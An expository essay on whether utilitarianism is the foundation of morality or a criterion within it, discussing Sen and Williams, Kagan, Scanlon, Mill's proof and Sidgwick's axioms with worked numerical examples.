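# Utilitarianism as the foundation of morality or as a criterion within it

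## What utilitarianism claims, and the question about its place

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Economists have also used this moral theory, for instance as a principle for designing taxes. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the first systematic account of it, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is true, and about whether it is the foundation of morality or only a test of right action that some deeper idea has to justify.

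According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*, Bentham and Mill wanted above all to get rid of useless and corrupt laws, so they needed a standard for showing that a law was bad. Bentham used utility as his standard, and considered a law bad if it caused misery without enough happiness to make up for it. Before Bentham, Francis Hutcheson, who died in 1746, had written that the best action procures "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers".

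According to Women in Parenthesis' *Anscombe on consequentialism* (2021), Bentham also coined the word "utilitarianism". "Consequentialism", the name for the wider family of theories on which outcomes alone decide whether an act is right, came much later. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced it in her 1958 article "Modern Moral Philosophy". Constantine Sandis (2020) points out in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe* that she meant it as an insult. The philosophers she was insulting soon adopted it. Anscombe did not count Mill as a consequentialist. She did count W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who thought that acts could be wrong in themselves, because he allowed that enough good could outweigh even the condemning of an innocent person. Most philosophers today would classify Mill as a consequentialist, but not Ross.

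### The criterion and its three parts

The debate uses a few ordinary words in exact senses. The good is whatever is worth wanting or bringing about, such as health or the end of a famine. The right is what a person ought to do, or at least may do. The two differ, since someone can agree that a result would be good and still deny that anyone may lie to get it. An outcome is the whole state of affairs that comes about if a person acts in a certain way, including remote effects and effects on strangers. Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Bentham and Mill thought it consisted in pleasure and the absence of pain, while many later utilitarians think it consists in people getting what they want. Nearly all modern utilitarians also count the well-being of animals.

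By the utilitarian criterion, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more total well-being, and otherwise it is wrong. If two acts tie for the most well-being, both are right. Producing the most well-being is enough to make an act right, and nothing else can. This is a criterion of rightness, a condition an act must meet to be right, and it leaves open how people should choose. A utilitarian may well advise people to use a decision procedure, or method for choosing, that is simpler than adding up everyone's well-being.

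The usual way of taking the criterion apart comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. With the philosopher Bernard Williams he edited a collection of essays on the theory, and in its introduction Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, present utilitarianism as a combination of three claims:

- Consequentialism: an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative.
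- Welfarism: the goodness of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it.
- Sum-ranking: the way to rank outcomes is to add up individual well-being.

Consequentialism holds that only outcomes bear directly on whether an act is right. For example, on the classic utilitarian account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, and the bare fact that the agent promised does not count. Consequentialism alone leaves open what makes an outcome good. Under welfarism, that depends on people's well-being, and under sum-ranking, each person's well-being is added together. The sum is impartial because a unit of well-being adds the same amount whoever enjoys it.

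### Three people and two policies

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect three people. The numbers are units of well-being, on the large assumption that different people's well-being can be compared on a single scale.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Policy B | 25 | 8 | 3 | 36 |

If these are the only options, the criterion selects B, in steps that each discard information. A full description of policy B would include who the three people are, what they hope for, how they are related and how the policy came about. Welfarism reduces all of that to the list 25, 8, 3. Sum-ranking reduces the list to 36. Consequentialism then judges the act by this total, so adopting B is right because 36 is more than 30. Sen and Williams object that persons count here no more than individual petrol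 tanks do in a study of how much petrol a country uses, where a tank is of no interest once the amount has been recorded.

The loss at the second step is easy to see with other figures. A policy that gave the three people 36, 0 and 0 would rank level with B, as would one that gave them 12 each. Averaging doesn't change the ranking while the number of people stays fixed, since it turns A's 30 and B's 36 into 10 and 12. Hutcheson's phrase about the greatest numbers doesn't settle the choice either, because B has the greater happiness but two of the three people do better under A.

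People often reply that utilitarianism favours equality in practice, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This reply doesn't apply to the example, where the figures are amounts of well-being, not money. It also requires everyone to get the same well-being from the same wealth. Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, two utilitarian economists, relied on it, but John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, calls it a bad argument for that reason. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes a person who, because of a disability, gets half as much well-being from any given income as someone he calls a pleasure-wizard. Suppose that the wizard's well-being is twice the square root of his income, that the disabled person's is the square root of hers, and that there are 100 units of income to share. An equal split gives about 14.1 and 7.1 units of well-being, a total of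 21.2. The split with the highest total, about 22.4, gives the wizard 80 units of income and the disabled person 20. She gets less money because she gets less well-being from it. Sen does not suggest that disability always has this effect, but he argues that where it does, maximising total well-being makes the disadvantage worse.

### Dropping one part at a time

A critic who dislikes this result need not reject the whole theory, because each of the three claims can go while the other two stay. Sum-ranking is the obvious candidate. Someone who judges an outcome by the well-being of its worst-off member is still a welfarist, and can still be a consequentialist, but will choose A, where the lowest figure is 10 and not 3. A milder change gives extra weight to the badly off without ignoring everyone else. Broome sets the two formulas side by side. Where *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the three people's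 levels of well-being and *G* is the goodness of the outcome, the utilitarian formula is

*G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃

and the formula of what philosophers call the priority view is

*G* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + *f*(*g*₃)

where *f* is a function that rises with well-being but rises more and more slowly. How much difference this makes depends on *f*. If *f* is the square root, A scores 9.49 and B scores 9.56, so B still wins, though only just. If *f* is the natural logarithm, A wins by 6.91 to 6.40. To accept the priority view is therefore not yet to have an answer about the two policies, since one also has to settle how much priority the worse off should get.

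A consequentialist can instead reject welfarism. The online textbook chapter *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* describes consequentialists who think that other things besides well-being are good in themselves. Suppose that policy B involves felling an ancient forest that nobody visits or cares about. A consequentialist who thinks the forest is valuable anyway, and sets its loss at 10 units, will add up well-being as before, get 36, subtract 10 and prefer A. Sum-ranking then applies only to the part of an outcome's goodness that consists of well-being. Sen and Williams give a more troubling case. Under a severely oppressive regime, a person may lack the courage even to want freedom, and it seems wrong to conclude that freedom has no value for her. A utilitarian can answer that freedom is part of her well-being whether she wants it or not. That may be so, but each thing that a utilitarian moves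 into "well-being" to save the theory leaves the theory with less content. Sen and Williams raise the same worry about economists who redefine "utility" and keep the old name.

The remaining option is to keep welfarism and sum-ranking and give up consequentialism. Someone who does this agrees that B has the better outcome but denies that this settles what to do. For example, the government might be able to bring in B only by breaking a solemn promise to the third person, and the promise would be a reason against B whatever the totals. A deontologist might argue this way, because deontology holds that factors other than the goodness of results, such as lying or killing, bear directly on whether an act is right. Broome also includes indirect forms of utilitarianism in this group, such as the view that people should follow the rules with the best results even when breaking them would do more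 good. Some economists reject consequentialism only in part, applying the criterion to governments but not to private individuals. Sen's *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), by contrast, sets out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

### What professional philosophers accept

Neither utilitarianism nor any of its rivals has majority support. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, about 23 per cent of those approached. Of these, 1,741 answered a question about normative ethics, the study of which acts are right and why. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 30.56 per cent accept or lean towards consequentialism, 32.05 per cent deontology and 36.99 per cent virtue ethics, which makes good character central.

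Respondents could endorse more than one view, so these groups overlap. Among those who endorsed a single view, 21.42 per cent chose consequentialism, 19.70 per cent deontology and 25.04 per cent virtue ethics, which puts consequentialism slightly ahead of deontology. The gaps are small and the response rate was low, so the order means little. The question was also about consequentialism in general, so the share who are utilitarians must be smaller, though the survey did not measure by how much. It also did not collect the consequentialists' reasons for their view.

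### What makes B right?

Reasons matter because the criterion identifies what is right without explaining why it is right. If B is right, that might be because morality is ultimately about total well-being, or because of something else that the total merely measures.

T. M. Scanlon's *Sen and Consequentialism* (2001) shows why the first of these explanations attracts people. Scanlon agrees that Sen's three claims are logically independent, but he thinks the appeal of the other two depends on welfarism (or, historically, on the belief that pleasure is the only good). If pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things of ultimate value, it is natural to think that more is better than less and that people morally ought to produce as much as possible. Ranking outcomes by total well-being requires a further idea. In the choice between A and B, more for the first person means less for the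 other two, so "more is better" settles the matter only for someone who thinks well-being is valuable as such, no matter whose it is. For that person, 36 is better than 30 in the way that a larger harvest is better than a smaller one.

Another explanation starts with the people. In a move from A to B, the first person gains 15 units and the other two lose 2 and 7. If these changes are given equal weight, the net gain is 6, which favours B. The arithmetic and the verdict are the same as before, but the total is now the result of giving people equal consideration rather than the goal. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Sen quotes, argued this way that giving "equal weight to the equal interests of all the parties" leads to utilitarianism.

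Some early utilitarians justified the utilitarian test in an entirely different way. John Gay, a clergyman who wrote before Bentham, held that the criterion of virtue is the will of God. God wants human beings to be happy, so human happiness is also "the criterion of virtue, but once removed". Gay could have compared the figures for A and B just as Bentham would and chosen B, but for Gay the total has authority only because God cares about it. Later utilitarians did without God, but Gay's theory and Hare's argument both base the utilitarian test on something more fundamental.

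One can even build the deeper idea into the numbers. Sen describes a way of choosing the scale so that equal gains in "utility" mean gains of equal social importance. The sum then always favours the right policy, but only because somebody has already decided how much each person's gain matters and set the figures to match. Sen says that this route to utilitarianism meets little resistance mainly because it claims so little. Traditional utilitarians make the bolder claim that the 25, the 8 and the 3 are facts about how three lives are going.

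The objection open to the third person, who gets 3 under B and would have had 10 under A, depends on which explanation is correct. If total well-being is the ultimate concern, she can only object that the principle is false, because there is nothing more basic to appeal to. If the total stands in for equal consideration, she can accept equal consideration and dispute the step from there to the sum. Sen provides support for this second objection. He observes that if people were all alike, giving equal weight to everyone's gains would also leave everyone equally well off, at least when dividing a fixed stock of goods. Because people differ, the two aims diverge, and it is far from clear that equal consideration requires attending only to gains and ignoring how well off each person ends up.

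## Three senses in which a moral theory can be a foundation

The third person's objection to policy B depended on whether anything lies beneath the principle of maximising total well-being. Philosophers who think that nothing does may call the principle the foundation of morality, or its bedrock. They could mean three different things by this:

- The principle is self-standing: it needs no further justification.
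- The principle is explanatory: it explains all other moral truths, such as the truth that breaking promises is usually wrong.
- The principle is comprehensive: it settles every moral question.

A principle can have one of these features and lack the others. In John Gay's theory, the test of human happiness can settle whether any act is right, but it isn't self-standing, because its authority comes from the will of God. W. D. Ross listed about seven basic duties, among them keeping promises and not harming people, and thought that each holds unless a weightier one opposes it. On his view these duties need no proof, but none of them explains the rest, and none settles every question, since keeping a promise can conflict with preventing harm.

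Sen and Williams warn against confusing two of these ideas. The first is that a rational person tests all her decisions by a single criterion. The second is that a single principle must justify whatever criteria she uses. They think both assumptions need an argument, because a person might reasonably have several values with no common measure. An explanatory foundation requires only the second, so it is no objection that people do well to use several criteria from day to day.

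Utilitarianism's criterion applies to every act, but people also ask moral questions about character and blame. Chappell (2024) argues in *Consequentialism* that someone can be a utilitarian about action and still need other ideas to answer those questions. In an example from Chappell (2020), *The Right Wrong-Makers*, an evil demon will destroy the world unless you acquire his vicious motives, and he offers you a pill that will instill them. A good person takes the pill. Her motives are then the most useful ones she could have, but they are also contemptible, since she now wants innocent people to suffer. A utilitarian who judges motives only by their usefulness has to approve of them, which seems to answer a different question from whether she is a good person.

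### Kagan's map of moral theories

Shelly Kagan's classification of moral theories deals mainly with explanation. Textbooks tend to give utilitarianism, contractarianism (on which the correct moral rules are those that rational bargainers would choose) and virtue theory a chapter each, as rival answers to the same question. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), Kagan says he thinks this is a mistake, because the three typically answer different questions. He later organised a textbook, *Normative Ethics* (1998), around the same classification.

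One question is which features of an act count towards its being right or wrong. Kagan calls these features normative factors. In his example, someone is drowning and you can reach her only by boat. The fact that rowing out would save her life counts in favour of doing it. If you would have to steal the boat, the violation of the owner's rights may count against it. If the drowning person is your wife, you may have a special obligation to her that you would not have to a stranger. Kagan sorts the plausible factors into four groups: the goodness of results, general constraints such as the one against harming people, special obligations such as those created by promises, and options, which leave people free to pursue their own projects when they could do more good some other way. These factors make an act right or wrong whether or not anyone thinks about them when deciding.

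A different question is why these factors count and others do not. To answer it, philosophers propose what Kagan calls foundational devices, which generate a list of factors and explain why they matter. For contractarians, the device is the choice of the bargainers. For ideal observer theorists, it is the approval of an observer who knows everything relevant and cares impartially about everyone. For consequentialists, it is the promotion of the overall good.

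Whoever picks a device must also decide what to apply it to, which Kagan calls the evaluative focal point. This can be acts, rules, motives or several other things, and it affects which factors emerge. For example, egoism's device is the agent's own interest. If you apply it directly to acts, the only factor left is the agent's own well-being. But you can instead judge acts by the rules it would best serve the agent to follow. That may bring back many ordinary factors, since a person who keeps promises may do better in life than one who doesn't. Kagan finds this rule egoism much more promising than the usual kind, and notes that philosophers have largely overlooked it.

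Even "acts" may be too vague a focal point. Portmore's *Foundational Consequentialism and Its Primary Evaluative Focal Point* uses the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, the next best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. If he accepted, he would never write it. So if we judge the single act of accepting by its outcome, he ought to decline. If we judge the whole series of accepting, reading and writing, which he could complete if he kept forming the right intentions, he ought to accept and write. A consequentialist who judges every act and every series of acts directly must therefore tell him both to decline and to accept and write the review, even though she ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases.

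Kagan thinks that utilitarianism is usually best read as a claim about factors, namely that the goodness of results is the only factor with weight of its own, and that well-being is the only thing that makes results good. Contractarianism is then a claim about the device, and virtue theory is a claim about the focal point, since virtue theorists think we should evaluate virtues first. In principle one person could accept all three. The claim about factors leaves open what explains it, but Kagan says that classical consequentialists often justified their view by appeal to the good at the foundational level too. He also concedes that the three views may turn out to be incompatible once someone works out the details. For example, perhaps no plausible set of bargainers would choose principles that made good results the only factor.

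A theory is foundational in Kagan's sense if it explains why certain factors count. It need not explain all of them, because different factors might have different sources. Kagan also expressly denies that foundational theories are "some sort of bedrock" that needs no further justification. If a device is plausible, that supports the factors it generates, and if the factors are plausible, that supports the device. Devices can also rest on one another. For example, egoism might generate contractarianism, which might generate rule consequentialism, which would then generate the factors.

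### The stolen boat in four combinations

Consequentialism can be a view about which factors matter morally or about why they matter. As a view about factors, it is the claim that only the goodness of results counts directly. As a view about foundations, it is the claim that whatever factors count do so because of their connection with promoting the overall good. A person can accept both views, only one of them, or neither.

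Someone who holds any of the four positions would probably steal the boat to save a life. To see where the positions differ, suppose instead that the swimmer is only tired. Taking the boat to fetch her would give her 5 units of well-being, and the owner, who has refused to lend it, would lose 4. Nobody else is affected.

| Where consequentialism holds | Does the theft count in itself? | To save a life | For a gain of 5 and a loss of 4 |
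|---|---|---|---|
| At both levels | No | Take the boat | Take the boat |
| At the foundation only | Yes | Take the boat | Probably leave it |
| Among the factors only | No | Take the boat | Take the boat |
| At neither level | Yes | Take the boat | Probably leave it |

A consequentialist at both levels thinks that morality is ultimately about promoting the good and applies that aim directly to acts. She counts the owner's loss as 4 units, and the fact that she would be stealing adds nothing further to the calculation.

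Rule consequentialism is the standard example of consequentialism at the foundation only. Its supporters ask which rules would have the best results, and these very likely include a rule against taking other people's property. The fact that an act is theft then counts against it in its own right, even when the act would do slightly more good than harm. The rule would still need an exception for emergencies. *Second order consequentialism* (Nilekani 2022), which defends consequentialism at the foundation, adopts the philosopher Brad Hooker's idea of building an exception for preventing disaster into the rules. Kagan says that a rule consequentialist who takes the good to be well-being deserves to be called a utilitarian at the foundation and a deontologist among the factors. The labels don't conflict, because "deontologist" describes what she thinks matters in an act and "utilitarian" describes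 why she thinks it matters.

It is less obvious how someone could be a consequentialist only about the factors, but Nilekani notes that Kagan has argued from a Kantian foundation to a consequentialist view of them. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, explores a similar route. Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Immanuel Kant, holds that moral principles bind us because they follow from the form of rational choice, not from a goal we already take for granted, such as happiness. Cummiskey grants this and asks why the resulting principle could not be consequentialist. Kant thought that reason requires us to make other people's happiness one of our ends, but that stricter duties limit how we may pursue it. Cummiskey replies that Kantians cannot simply assume these limits, because they are the point at issue. Kantians also test a principle by asking whether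 an agent's purposes would be defeated if everybody acted on it. A consequentialist's purposes would not be defeated, since there would be more good if everybody promoted it.

Cummiskey concludes only that the question is open, and his argument leaves a large gap. A Kantian may say that nothing has value unless a rational agent would choose it, so there is no independent good for us to maximise. Cummiskey accepts that correct moral reasoning must determine which ends we promote. He would still need to show that we may add up the value of those ends across people, so that the swimmer's 5 outweighs the owner's 4. If he could show that, the Kantian would take the boat just as a utilitarian does, but out of respect for the demands of reason.

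T. M. Scanlon's theory in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (1982), an essay in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, illustrates the last combination. On this view an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. The owner could perhaps reasonably reject a rule that let strangers use his property whenever they gained slightly more than he lost. He could hardly reject one that let them use it to save a life, because Scanlon thinks it unreasonable to refuse a burden when every alternative would put a much greater one on somebody else. The theft therefore counts in itself, and the explanation is an agreement between people rather than the promotion of any total.

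In both versions of the case, the first and third rows of the table give the same verdicts, and so do the second and fourth. Two people can therefore agree about every boat case and still disagree about the foundation, so cases like this one directly test only claims about factors. The intuition that it is wrong to take the boat for a net gain of 1 unit counts against utilitarianism as a claim about the factors, but a rule consequentialist can share that intuition.

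### Scanlon's philosophical utilitarianism

Scanlon drew a distinction much like Kagan's in his essay, ten years before Kagan. He uses "philosophical utilitarianism" for a thesis about the subject matter of morality, that the only fundamental moral facts are facts about individual well-being. He separates this thesis from utilitarianism as a normative doctrine, a view about what people ought to do, because people can reach the doctrine without starting from the thesis. An intuitionist, who thinks that we simply recognise certain moral truths as self-evident, might recognise the utilitarian principle as one of them. A contractualist might believe that everyone would have to agree to it.

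Scanlon nevertheless thinks the doctrine gets most of its influence from the philosophical thesis. Lives can clearly go better or worse, and it is easy to understand why such facts should move us. It is much harder to say what kind of fact an act's wrongness could be if it doesn't depend on anyone's well-being. Someone who decides that there are no such facts is already close to normative utilitarianism. If she also thinks everyone counts equally, she can go from well-being to the greatest total much as in Scanlon's later essay on Sen. This reasoning leaves open whether the standard applies to acts, rules or habits. Scanlon suggests that this would explain how people can be convinced that some form of utilitarianism must be correct while being quite unsure which.

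Scanlon offers contractualism as a rival to the philosophical thesis. He claims only that its success would remove one influential argument for the normative doctrine, not that it would refute the doctrine, which might follow from contractualism itself. He thinks it unlikely, though, that the utilitarian criterion for acts would follow.

Scanlon and Kagan agree up to this point. Both distinguish what makes acts right from the explanation of why it does, and both allow that an agreement could in principle lead to utilitarianism. Scanlon also has his own version of factors. He says that killing someone for pleasure is a feature that makes an act wrong, because anyone could reasonably reject principles that permitted it. He likewise holds that well-being matters because people could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave theirs no weight, so he considers it important but not fundamental.

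Scanlon and Kagan classify some theorists differently. Scanlon counts rule utilitarianism as a form of the normative doctrine, whereas for Kagan a rule utilitarian is a deontologist about the factors. A "normative utilitarian" in Scanlon's sense may therefore think that the theft counts against taking the boat, which no utilitarian about factors can think. For Scanlon, the intuitionist has a philosophical theory about the nature of morality, but in Kagan's classification she has a view about factors with no foundational device behind it.

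The two foundations also differ in depth. Kagan allows a foundational theory to rest on another one. Scanlon's philosophical utilitarian claims that moral explanation stops at well-being, so she treats well-being as fundamental in the explanatory sense. A consequentialist at Kagan's foundational level can disagree with her on two points. He may think that beauty or knowledge makes outcomes better apart from anyone's well-being, and he may also think that something deeper explains why we should promote good outcomes at all.

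### Is the line between factors and foundations always clear?

Rule consequentialism can be hard to classify. The table was based on the assumption that rule consequentialists care about rules because they care about promoting the good. But the online textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a different case for the theory, which is that it gives an impartial justification for moral rules that people already find plausible. Someone who accepts it for that reason is still a consequentialist at the foundation if the question is what makes a rule correct, because in her theory the rule's good results do. She may not be one if the question is what convinced her, because she may have no prior commitment to promoting the good. Kagan's definition concerns what makes the rules correct, but people arguing about "the foundation of morality" often switch between the two questions.

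A more awkward problem concerns the factors themselves. Chappell argues that the criterion of a moral theory may only summarise what makes acts right or wrong. If you kick Joe for no reason, your act fails to maximise value, as every wrong act does on the utilitarian view, but Chappell thinks it is wrong because it harms Joe. Kicking Jane would be wrong for a different reason, because she matters separately. Someone who had to choose which of them would suffer should feel torn, but nobody should feel torn between Joe's left shin and his right. On this view, Kagan's single utilitarian factor, the goodness of results, divides into the swimmer's life, the owner's loss and so on for everyone affected. The verdicts stay the same, but "goodness of results" no longer names what makes the rescue right. It doesn't explain why the swimmer matters either, so it seems to fall between the two levels.

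Chappell's treatment of divine commands raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that an act is right when God commands it, and that God commands us to relieve suffering. Chappell holds that, on a simple version of this theory, being commanded is what makes the act right, because a good believer would want to obey for its own sake and would want to relieve suffering only as a way of obeying. It would also be natural to put the command at the foundation and the relief of suffering among the factors, and the same acts would be right on either classification. Chappell's test is what a good person would care about for its own sake, and someone who rejects that test will draw the line elsewhere.

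The claim that a principle explains other moral truths also needs care. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that moral principles do not explain why particular acts are right or wrong. One such principle is that an act is required if and only if, and because, it maximises happiness. If the "because" gives the full explanation, then the fact that rowing out maximises happiness already explains why you must row out, and the principle adds nothing. If we leave out the "because", the principle states only that two features always go together, which explains nothing. We cannot explain why a ball is red by noting that it is red and round and that whatever is red and round is red. Berker considers the reply that there are two kinds of explanation, one specific to morality, and argues that any plausible version of it is circular.

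If Berker is right, no principle, not even the principle of utility, is a foundation in the explanatory sense. A utilitarian can instead say that facts about well-being provide the explanation, which is how Scanlon formulates philosophical utilitarianism anyway. Kagan's contractarian device may survive in the same way, since he describes it as the fact that bargainers would choose certain rules. But Berker also denies that principles explain why factors count, so his view would threaten a foundation that consisted only of a further principle.

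Nilekani defends a sharp line between the factors and the foundation against the complaint that it is a needless complication. He points out that people can agree about the factors while disagreeing about the foundation, though he calls this a relatively weak argument. He thinks our reasons for acting supply a better one. For example, a person's reason for being someone who keeps promises might be consequentialist, contractualist or Kantian. He also describes a theory of the factors as one that tells us how to make moral decisions. That isn't quite Kagan's view, since Kagan's factors make acts right whether or not anyone consults them.

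Nilekani is more convincing on the old objection that rule consequentialism collapses because the rule with the best results is to do whatever has the best results. He points out that even if the objection succeeded, "what is right?" and "why is it right?" would remain separate questions. If it did succeed, a consequentialist foundation would always lead to consequentialism about the factors. The second row of the table would then be empty, and anyone who thought it wrong to take the boat for a net gain of 1 unit would have a reason to reject the foundation too.

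## Arguments that the principle stands on its own: Mill, Sidgwick, Moore and Smart

Utilitarians who think their principle needs no deeper support must still answer people who doubt it. John Stuart Mill pointed to what people desire, and Henry Sidgwick appealed to self-evidence. G. E. Moore first tried to settle the matter by definition but eventually appealed to self-evidence too, while J. J. C. Smart thought there was nothing to prove.

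### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), accepts that nobody can prove an ultimate principle in the ordinary sense. But he thinks there is a "larger meaning of the word proof", in which someone can offer considerations that give the intellect reason to accept a doctrine. He offers them in his fourth chapter, in three steps:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
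2. Each person desires his own happiness. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.
3. People desire nothing except happiness, counting whatever is a part of happiness or a means to it. So happiness is the only end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct, including moral conduct.

Moore made the best-known objection to the comparison with sight. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that aren't worth desiring. Moore thought Mill had defined "desirable" as "desired".

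Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, reads the comparison more charitably. If a tomato looks red to you, that is evidence that it is red, though you may be mistaken and "red" doesn't mean "looks red to me". On this reading, Mill thinks that to desire something is, in part, to see it as good, so desires are evidence of what is good, as colour experiences are evidence of colour. This fits Mill's description of desire as "the sole evidence", and it makes his conclusion more modest. Some people's desire for revenge, for example, would be some evidence that revenge is good, though stronger evidence could outweigh it.

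Others have tried to defend Mill by saying that desire shows only that people *can* desire happiness, since nobody ought to desire what he is unable to desire. Sayre-McCord objects that this leaves Mill with no positive reason to think happiness good. If people's desires made happiness good, desire would be more fundamental than well-being, but if desires are only evidence that happiness is good, well-being can still be what is most fundamental.

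The move from each person's happiness to the general happiness has drawn even more criticism. F. H. Bradley thought Mill could mean either that everybody desires his own pleasure and therefore desires his own pleasure, which is trivial, or that everybody desires his own pleasure and therefore desires everybody else's, which doesn't follow. Mill meant neither. In an 1868 letter to Henry Jones, who had asked about the sentence, he wrote that he did not mean that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, though he thought it would be in a good state of society. He meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's a good and C's a good, "the sum of all these goods must be a good" (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*, 1972).

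This answers Bradley, because the argument no longer depends on anyone's desiring the general happiness, but it falls well short of utilitarianism. The third person, who did badly under policy B, can agree that its total of 36 units is a good, and that policy A's total of 30 is too. But Mill's letter contains no reason to think that 36 shared unequally is better than 30 shared equally. That conclusion requires sum-ranking, which Mill assumes. Moore later denied the general assumption behind sum-ranking, arguing that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

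Mill also moves from "a good to that person" to "a good". Sayre-McCord thinks he can do this if people want happiness for themselves because they see happiness as good, since they must then admit that other people's happiness is good too. The move fails for someone who sees value in happiness only when it is her own. Sayre-McCord takes Mill to assume that nobody has desires of that kind, and admits that it would be hard to settle whether anyone does.

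Mill knew that people seem to want many things besides happiness. He answers that things people first want as means can become parts of their happiness. Money is originally worth no more than a heap of "glittering pebbles", but a miser comes to want it for itself, and losing it makes him miserable. Virtue can become part of a good person's happiness in the same way.

The difficulty is what "part of happiness" means. If it covers whatever a person wants for its own sake, of course people want only happiness, and Mill has told us nothing about human nature. If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, as Mill defines it, the claim looks false, since someone may want to know the truth about a dead friend and expect only pain from it. Mill says that this is a question of fact, to be decided by observing ourselves and other people. Yet he also calls it "a physical and metaphysical impossibility"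 to desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant, which self-observation couldn't establish. Sayre-McCord doesn't fully endorse the proof, largely because he rejects Mill's psychology.

1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests that virtuous people only seem to desire virtue for itself, because they have come to connect it so closely with pleasure. This preserves the third step of Mill's proof, the claim that happiness is the only end, but it means his statement that people desire virtue "disinterestedly, for itself" isn't literally true. Without the third step, as Mill says, happiness is only "one of the criteria of morality". Knowledge or fairness might be others, and the principle of utility would not settle every question.

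### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought Mill's argument had a gap. If many people each desire a different part of the general happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the whole, and an aggregate of people cannot have a desire that none of its members has. Besides, a standard of conduct has to concern what each individual ought to aim at, and facts about desire don't establish that. Sidgwick thought only an intuition could fill the gap, meaning a proposition that a person can see to be true by reflecting on it, as she can see that equals added to equals make equals.

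Sidgwick reported that "I ought to speak the truth" and "I ought to keep my promises", however true they might be, were not self-evident to him. He did find three more abstract principles self-evident.

Sidgwick's principle of justice forbids treating two people differently merely because they are different people. If it is wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way unless their natures or circumstances differ in some relevant respect. Sidgwick admits that this principle doesn't give complete guidance. In practice, it puts the burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way he would complain of himself.

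Prudence requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. A person may prefer a present good to a future one because it is more certain, but not simply because it comes sooner.

Sidgwick bases benevolence on two intuitions. One is that, from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. He infers that each of us must give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know about or achieve.

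To see how this leads towards utilitarianism, suppose one person could have 10 units of well-being in each of the next three years, or else 25, 8 and 3. The uneven option is more prudent, because the total is larger and dates don't matter in themselves. Sidgwick thinks we form the idea of universal good in the same way, by combining the goods of different individuals as we combine one person's goods at different times. If the 25, 8 and 3 go to three different people instead, the result is policy B.

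Sidgwick still needed to show that the good is happiness, which he thought required a separate and more indirect argument. He also conceded that he had established only that benevolence is one moral axiom, which, he writes in a later chapter, "does not prove that it is *sole* or *supreme*". To show that it is, a utilitarian has to work through the rules that other moralists accept. She has to show that people already make exceptions to the rule against lying, for instance, and need some further principle to decide which exceptions are legitimate. Then she has to show that utilitarianism supports most of common-sense morality and fills its gaps. The full case for utilitarianism therefore depends on its fit with ordinary moral judgements as well as on the axioms.

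Sidgwick's principle of benevolence also assumes more than the equal importance of persons. It assumes that a unit of well-being has the same importance whoever gets it. Suppose that the third person, at 3 units, could either gain 5 or let someone at 25 gain 6. Sidgwick's principle requires her to let the other person gain, because that gain is greater. A supporter of the priority view, who gives extra weight to the badly off, can agree that no individual matters more than any other and still disagree with Sidgwick about this case. If she measures goodness by the natural logarithm of each person's well-being, the third person's gain counts for 0.98 and the other's for 0.22. She is still impartial, because she applies the same formula to everybody.

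### Egoism and the dualism of practical reason

The objection that troubled Sidgwick most came from the egoist, who thinks it rational to aim at his own greatest happiness. If the egoist could give up 10 units of well-being so that a stranger would gain 12, benevolence would support the sacrifice, but he would ask why he should make it.

Sidgwick has an answer for an egoist who says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. That egoist must admit that a stranger's equal happiness is just as good. But the argument doesn't apply to an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the rational end *for him*. Sidgwick couldn't dismiss this position, because he thought it contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he did not see how to prove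 that the distinction makes no difference to what a person should ultimately aim at.

Sidgwick did have one good reply to the egoist. If the egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for another person's, we may ask him why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one. David Hume had held that the self is only a series of connected experiences, and on that view it isn't obvious why one part of the series should care more about another part than about anyone else's feelings. But this casts doubt on prudence without supporting benevolence.

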